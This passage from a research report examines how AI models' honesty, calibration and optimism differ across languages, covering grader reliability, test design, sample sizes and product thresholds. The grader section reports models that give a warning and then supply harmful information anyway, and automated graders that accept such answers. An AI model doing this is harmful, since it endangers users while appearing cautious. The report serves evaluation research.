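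Machine translation into Cantonese needed heavy editing because it kept slipping into Mandarin and into simplified characters, which people in Hong Kong don't normally use. English names were also a problem because they made a prompt a mixture of two languages. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. Adapted prompts are more natural but harder to compare across languages, because a model that does worse on one may be struggling with the new subject and not with the language.

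### Automated graders

Tests with written answers usually use another language model to mark the answers. Vij and colleagues had people mark the same answers as the automated grader and counted how often the two disagreed. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Grader disagreed with people |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
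| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Most often, the model gave a warning and then provided harmful information anyway, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. An honesty grader could easily make a similar mistake with an answer that opens with "I'm not certain" and then invents details. The Cantonese markers also found the grader overconfident about whether unfamiliar material, such as a poem the model might have made up, was real.

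Human markers weren't fully reliable either, since some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few people to check one another's work. But when the English and non-English versions of an answer got different marks, the answers themselves differed in more than 80% of cases, so the markers' subjectivity probably wasn't the main cause of the different marks.

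Indirect language may be especially hard to grade. The models tended to avoid refusing directly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and in Cantonese they sometimes just offered a harmless alternative. They may admit ignorance indirectly too. Suppose a model admits that it doesn't know on 40% of the questions it can't answer, in both English and Japanese. If the grader recognizes every admission in English but misses a quarter of them in Japanese, the measured rates will be 40% and 30%, and the model will look less honest in Japanese.

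How much a disagreement rate matters depends on the direction of the disagreements. If the grader is too lenient as often as it is too strict, the errors cancel out in the average, although they still make the result noisier. If every disagreement in Japanese went the same way, the Japanese average would be off by 18.9 points. Comparing two models in Japanese is safer than comparing Japanese results with English ones, because the grader may make similar errors with both models.

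### A procedure for comparing languages

No study described so far avoids all of these problems, but most have known solutions. A good test of honesty across languages could work as follows.

1. Collect two sets of questions. One contains the same questions in every language, to show what happens when only the language changes. Native speakers write the other from scratch in each language, about things that people there would ask. Then translate the second set into English as well, because otherwise a model's poor results on, say, local Marathi news could come from either the news or the Marathi.

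2. Have people translate the shared questions, and have other native speakers answer them without seeing the English. Drop or repair any question that confuses them. Use the same kind of translator for every language.

3. Measure accuracy first. Ask each question neutrally several times in each language, and record which answers the model reliably gets right. Pressure tests should then use questions that it knows in both languages, and abstention tests those that it knows in neither. Otherwise a model can appear less honest in Telugu just because it knows less in Telugu.

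4. Ask for the probability of both the good outcome and the bad one, in separate conversations. To compare optimism between languages, use the average chance of success from the two answers rather than Skew. For calibration, use events or answers that someone can check.

5. Apply pressure in the language of the question, with wording by native speakers. A literal translation of "Are you sure?" may be ruder or milder than the original. Also challenge some wrong answers, to distinguish a model that stands by what it knows from one that ignores the user.

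6. Get native speakers to mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They need separate categories for indirect admissions of ignorance, answers in the wrong language and gibberish. In one of Vij and colleagues' examples, a model answered a Telugu question with a mixture of Telugu and English about an unrelated film star, which is hard to describe as either honest or dishonest.

7. Publish the correct, incorrect and abstention rates for each language with their margins of error. Calculate the margins by resampling questions, not individual answers, because repeated replies to one question aren't independent.

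The third step means that the results may not extend to obscure questions, because questions that a model knows in both English and Telugu are likely to be easy and widely discussed. Publishing the results for all the questions alongside those for the matched ones would show how much this matters.

### How many questions a 5-point difference needs

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right in English and 75% in Tamil, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of questions they need in each language is roughly:

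n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the difference, 0.05, and V measures how much the results vary from question to question. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

If the researchers use different questions in each language, V is the sum of the two variances, 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3475. They need 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 questions in each language.

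Using the same questions in both languages means the test needs fewer of them, because questions that the model gets right in both languages or wrong in both no longer add noise. V becomes the share of questions on which the two results differ, minus d². If the model gets 10% right only in English and 5% right only in Tamil, V is 0.15 − 0.0025 = 0.1475, and about 460 questions are enough.

| Design | Questions in each language |
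|---|---|
| Different questions in each language | 1,090 |
| Same questions, results differ on 25% of them | 780 |
| Same questions, results differ on 15% | 460 |
| Same questions, results differ on 15%, twelve languages each compared with English | 810 |

The last row corrects for making twelve comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm. It divides the 5% risk by twelve, which raises 1.96 to about 2.87. With 100 shared questions and one comparison, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so finding no difference between languages in a study that small doesn't rule out a 5-point difference.

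Measuring abstention takes many more questions, because only those the model can't answer count. Researchers need about 1,560 such questions in each language to distinguish a 50% rate of admitting ignorance in English from a 45% rate in Tamil, if the two sets of questions don't overlap. If the model fails on a quarter of the questions, they would have to ask it about 6,240 in each language. Fewer are needed if the questions are very obscure, because the model fails on more of them. At the failure rate reported for Mythos Preview on ECLeKTic, about 2,300 in each language would be enough.

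The researchers could save money by having an automated grader mark every answer and correcting its average with a sample that people also mark. But if the grader disagrees with people as often as it did in Japanese, a sample of 200 answers would leave a margin of error of 5 to 6 points on the correction alone, which is more than the difference they want to detect. Reducing that to 2 points would take 1,500 to 1,800 answers. The test has only 460 questions per language, so native speakers might as well mark all the answers.

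## What uneven biases mean for products used worldwide

Once a company has measured a model's bias in each language, it can remove the bias with one correction if the size is the same everywhere. Without that correction, the model makes the same mistake in every country. If the bias differs by language, the company needs a separate correction for each language, and some users get worse answers than others until those corrections are made.

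### One bias everywhere or a different one in each language

If a model overstates every new business's chance of success by 10 points in all languages, its developer can measure the bias in English and subtract 10 points in every language. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, GPT-5.4's Skew was nearly uniform, between +9.0 and +11.5 in all six languages. Mistral Small's Skew was +9.6 in English and +20.1 in Chinese, so a correction based on English would leave more than half of the Chinese Skew uncorrected.

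A uniform bias is a particular problem for anyone who diversifies. A fund might use one model to assess 25 businesses in 25 countries. If the errors were independent and typically about 10 points, the error in the average would be only about 10 / √25 = 2 points. If the model is 10 points too optimistic about every business, the average is also 10 points too high, and adding more countries doesn't reduce the error.

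People can also mistake agreement for confirmation. If a bank in Brazil and a bank in Poland reach the same forecast, they may have asked the same model. A bias that differs by language is easier to notice than one shared across languages, because asking the same question in both languages gives different answers. No study seems to have measured how often such shared errors matter in real products.

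An uneven bias leads to unequal treatment of users even when a company applies the same rule to all of them. Yao and colleagues cite 2021 work by Erik Jones and colleagues, which showed that accepting only a model's confident answers can widen the gaps between groups.

### A million accepted answers in each language

A company might use a customer service system that accepts a model's answer when the model's confidence passes a threshold and sends all other questions to staff. Suppose the company sets the threshold so that 95% of accepted English answers are right, then uses the same threshold for Arabic and Tamil. The table applies the average results of Du and colleagues' 25 models to a million accepted answers in each language.

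| | English | Arabic | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that are right | 95.0% | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| Wrong answers per million accepted | 50,000 | 76,000 | 100,000 |

Tamil speakers get wrong answers twice as often as English speakers, and the company might not notice. If 90% of its accepted answers are in English and 5% are in each of the other two languages, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 7.6% + 0.05 × 10% = 5.4%, close to the 5% it planned for.

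The company has several ways to respond.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each language | A few hundred marked answers per language | More questions wait for staff in some languages |
| Working in English first | Good translation | Mistranslation and loss of local knowledge |
| A model for each language | Tests of each model in each language | Can create new differences in bias |
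| Numbers in place of words | Well-calibrated numbers | Doesn't correct the numbers |
| Asking about both outcomes and averaging | Two questions instead of one | Doesn't remove consistent optimism |

### A threshold for each language

Setting each language's threshold using 200 marked answers would cut wrong answers to about 54,000 per million accepted in Arabic and 55,000 in Tamil. But fewer answers would pass these stricter thresholds. At 95% accuracy, the models could handle about 85% of English questions, 72% of Arabic ones and 60% of Tamil ones.

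Out of a million Tamil questions, the English threshold accepts about 800,000 answers, of which 80,000 are wrong. The Tamil threshold accepts 600,000, of which 30,000 are wrong. Switching to the Tamil threshold therefore sends 200,000 more questions to staff and avoids 50,000 errors. If the staff answer correctly, the switch saves money when an error costs more than four times as much as having a person handle a question.

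Accepted answers in Tamil would then be as reliable as those in other languages, but 40% of Tamil questions would wait for a person, compared with 15% of English ones. Adjusting thresholds alone can't equalize both error rates and waiting without making the English service worse, because the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil.

Yao and colleagues tried a stricter procedure for setting thresholds, but it had the same problem. With 500 marked answers per language, Perplexity's model could handle 78% of English requests but an average of only 46% in the other languages.

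They also tried a method that gives each request a set of possible answers, large enough to include the right one 90% of the time, and acts only when the set contains a single answer. Using a separate threshold for each language met the 90% target in every language on average. But it widened the gap between English and the worst-served language from 30 to 51 points, partly because OpenAI's model rounds its probabilities to two decimals.

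A company that checked only calibration could miss the problem. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on regional languages of Indonesia such as Javanese and Madurese. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was no higher in these languages than in Indonesian, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

When Jev's least confident 10 to 30% of decisions went to a small classifier trained on local data, the combination did at least as well as the better of the two systems alone. This avoids sending those decisions to people, but the classifier needs training data. In nine of ten regional languages, classifiers working alone needed more than 500 labeled examples to match Jev.

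### Working in English first

A company can close much of the gap between languages by translating requests into English, as Yao and colleagues did, or by just having the model reason in English, as Alfarano and colleagues did. Both approaches have drawbacks.

Accepting more answers can also mean accepting more errors. After translation, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna automatically handled 58% of Swahili requests instead of 36%, but its error rate on those it handled rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. Out of 1,000 requests, it would handle 220 more and make about 20 more errors.

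Translation also adds mistakes. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally performed better when they reasoned in English, but it traced a substantial share of their wrong answers to mistranslation. Translating the answer back can also introduce errors. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) describes a Malay question about food in which the final translator used the calendar sense of an ambiguous word when given only the English answer, but the food sense when also given the original question and the reasoning. A translator could similarly distort a hedge by using a phrase that sounds more or less certain to local readers than the original.

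Translation works less well for questions about local life. In *CulturALL* (2026), which tests models on culturally specific tasks, translating the prompts into English reduced accuracy by 8.08%, to 36.4%.

But the better choice may depend on the language. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) compared English with 13 other languages in about 80 models. It used questions about local culture and questions that needed no local knowledge, and adjusted for difficulty. The table shows what its average results would mean for a question that a model gets right half the time in English.

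| | Chance of being right in the local language |
|---|---|
| General question, Telugu or Nepali | 23% |
| Local question, Telugu or Nepali | 43% |
| General question, Chinese | 39% |
| Local question, Chinese | 62% |

For a question about a local festival, English therefore still works slightly better than Telugu, but Chinese works better than English. The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of local languages on local questions, because those questions came from regional tests and were translated into English, whereas the general questions were originally written in English.

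Products can also translate text into languages other than English. Giving Jev the Indonesian version of a sentence instead of the regional-language version raised its accuracy by up to 37.2 points. This is a best case, because the Indonesian sentences were the originals, and native speakers had translated the regional versions from them.

### A different model for each language

In Du and colleagues' study, models built on Qwen3.8 did far worse in Tamil than those built on Gemma 4, but in Arabic the two groups lost similar amounts of accuracy (3.8 and 4.3 points). The company in the example could therefore gain a lot by choosing its Tamil model carefully, but little by doing the same for Arabic.

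Using different models for different languages can also create an uneven bias, even when each model's own bias is fairly even across languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Skew of −7.7 in English, and Llama 3.3 had one of +15.4 in Russian. A company that used Sonnet for English and Llama for Russian would have a 23-point gap between its users, although neither model's Skew changes by more than 2.3 points between the two languages. Such a company should compare the models' judgments as well as their accuracy.

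### Numbers in place of words

Stating confidence as a number avoids the problem that "likely" suggests different probabilities to different readers. But if answers given with 90% confidence in Tamil are right 80% of the time, displaying the number only makes the overconfidence more explicit, so the company needs to recalibrate the model's confidence first. Even then, readers may not take the number literally. In the climate survey in 17 languages, most of the readers' estimates fell outside the numerical range printed in the sentence.

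Asking the model to correct itself doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, only about a third of its Skew.

### Asking about both outcomes

Another option is to ask for the probability of success and the probability of failure in separate conversations, then combine the answers:

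estimated chance of success = (P(good) + 100 − P(bad)) / 2

Suppose a bakery really has a 50% chance of surviving its first year. A model gives it a 62% chance of surviving and a 58% chance of closing, which implies a 42% chance of surviving. Averaging the two survival estimates gives (62 + 42) / 2 = 52%, so the error falls from 12 points to 2.

Suppose the model gives 62% and 38%. The combined estimate is (62 + 62) / 2 = 62%, so averaging has removed none of the optimism, and Skew would not reveal it.

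The general rule is:

error in the combined estimate = (error in P(good) − error in P(bad)) / 2

Averaging removes the error if the model overestimates both outcomes by the same amount. It halves the error if only the answer about success is wrong. If the model overestimates success and underestimates failure by the same amount, the whole error remains. A model might have a different mix of these errors in each language, so averaging could work well in English and badly in Spanish.

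Averaging can even make an estimate worse. The *Beyond Calibration* study of Qwen3.8-27B used questions with three possible labels, exactly one of which was right, so the correct probabilities had to average one-third for "this label applies" and two-thirds for "this label doesn't apply". The model's stated probabilities were too high by an average of 0.9 points for the first statement and 4.6 for the second. Averaging the first probability with one minus the second would give an average error of (0.9 − 4.6) / 2, or about −1.9 points, twice the size of the error from asking only whether the label applies.

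Without outcomes to check against, the company can't tell which of these cases it is in. Averaging the two answers is a reasonable default when they conflict, but it can't replace calibration against real results.

### Should a model follow local norms of doubt?

Correcting a model's numbers doesn't settle how it should put them into words. Rathi and colleagues argue that expressions of certainty have to suit the language, though others might prefer one standard for everyone.

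The best argument for following local norms is that a phrase communicates whatever its readers take it to mean. A word-for-word translation of an English hedge can convey more or less doubt than the original. In the bilingual experiment, Japanese speakers often relied on answers despite a hedge, so a Japanese "I think" may be a poor warning. Directness also failed with the Chinese speakers in *Pushback in a Haystack*.

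The best argument for one standard is that someone asking whether two drugs are safe together needs to know the risk, whatever language they speak. Local norms are generalizations about millions of people, and a Spanish speaker in Madrid may not share the habits of one in Lima. The norms also developed between people, who can learn how often a colleague is right when they say "definitely". If a model copied a local habit of emphasis, its developer could excuse confident errors, such as GPT-4o's in Mandarin, as good style. A single standard is also easier for outsiders to check.

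Much of this disagreement disappears if the standard applies to what readers understand rather than to the words the model uses. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. In Chinese, it could use the phrase for "very likely", which the median Chinese participant in Harris and colleagues' study read as 70%. British students generally read such phrases as further from 50%, so a plain "likely" might convey 70% in English. Readers of both languages would then correctly expect the answer to be right about 70% of the time.

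A company can test whether readers trust a model's answers as much as they should by showing people answers in their own language, asking how likely each answer is to be right, and comparing their estimates with the model's accuracy. It could set the same maximum gap between estimates and accuracy for every language. Where readers have stopped noticing a polite hedge, the model can keep the hedge and add a number or a reason for doubt.

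The two positions still conflict if being polite means leaving out the doubt altogether. The case for one standard is stronger in that case, because readers can't allow for a risk that nobody has told them about.

### What companies and governments have promised

The most prominent commitment of 2026 on multilingual testing came from the India AI Impact Summit in February. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on behalf of leading AI companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam, according to Outlook Business's *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

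Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports a commitment to produce evidence about how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills. A second commitment is to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations. Fortune (2026) describes both as voluntary.

Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* summarizes the aim of the commitment on evaluations as making AI systems more effective across languages and countries. The commitment does not appear to address judgment bias specifically. Calibration could be part of its aim, but a company could also meet it by improving and reporting accuracy alone.

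*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), by four civil society researchers, welcomes the commitment but warns that it could become a box-checking exercise. It cites Microsoft research showing that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. It also points out that a health test translated from English may omit questions that matter in India, such as those about tuberculosis. It calls for independent testing and published results but doesn't discuss confidence or optimism.

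Governments have also tested models jointly, as in the exercise Vij and colleagues reported. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the aim of such testing as finding out whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. This is a separate question from whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

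Company reports leave a similar gap. Anthropic's September system card gave no breakdown of its honesty results by language.

Du and colleagues propose that leaderboards report accuracy and calibration for each language, using human translations. Yao and colleagues propose that evaluations report what share of requests a system handles automatically in each language, at the threshold it actually uses. To do this, companies that already mark answers for a multilingual accuracy test would mainly need to record the model's confidence in each answer.
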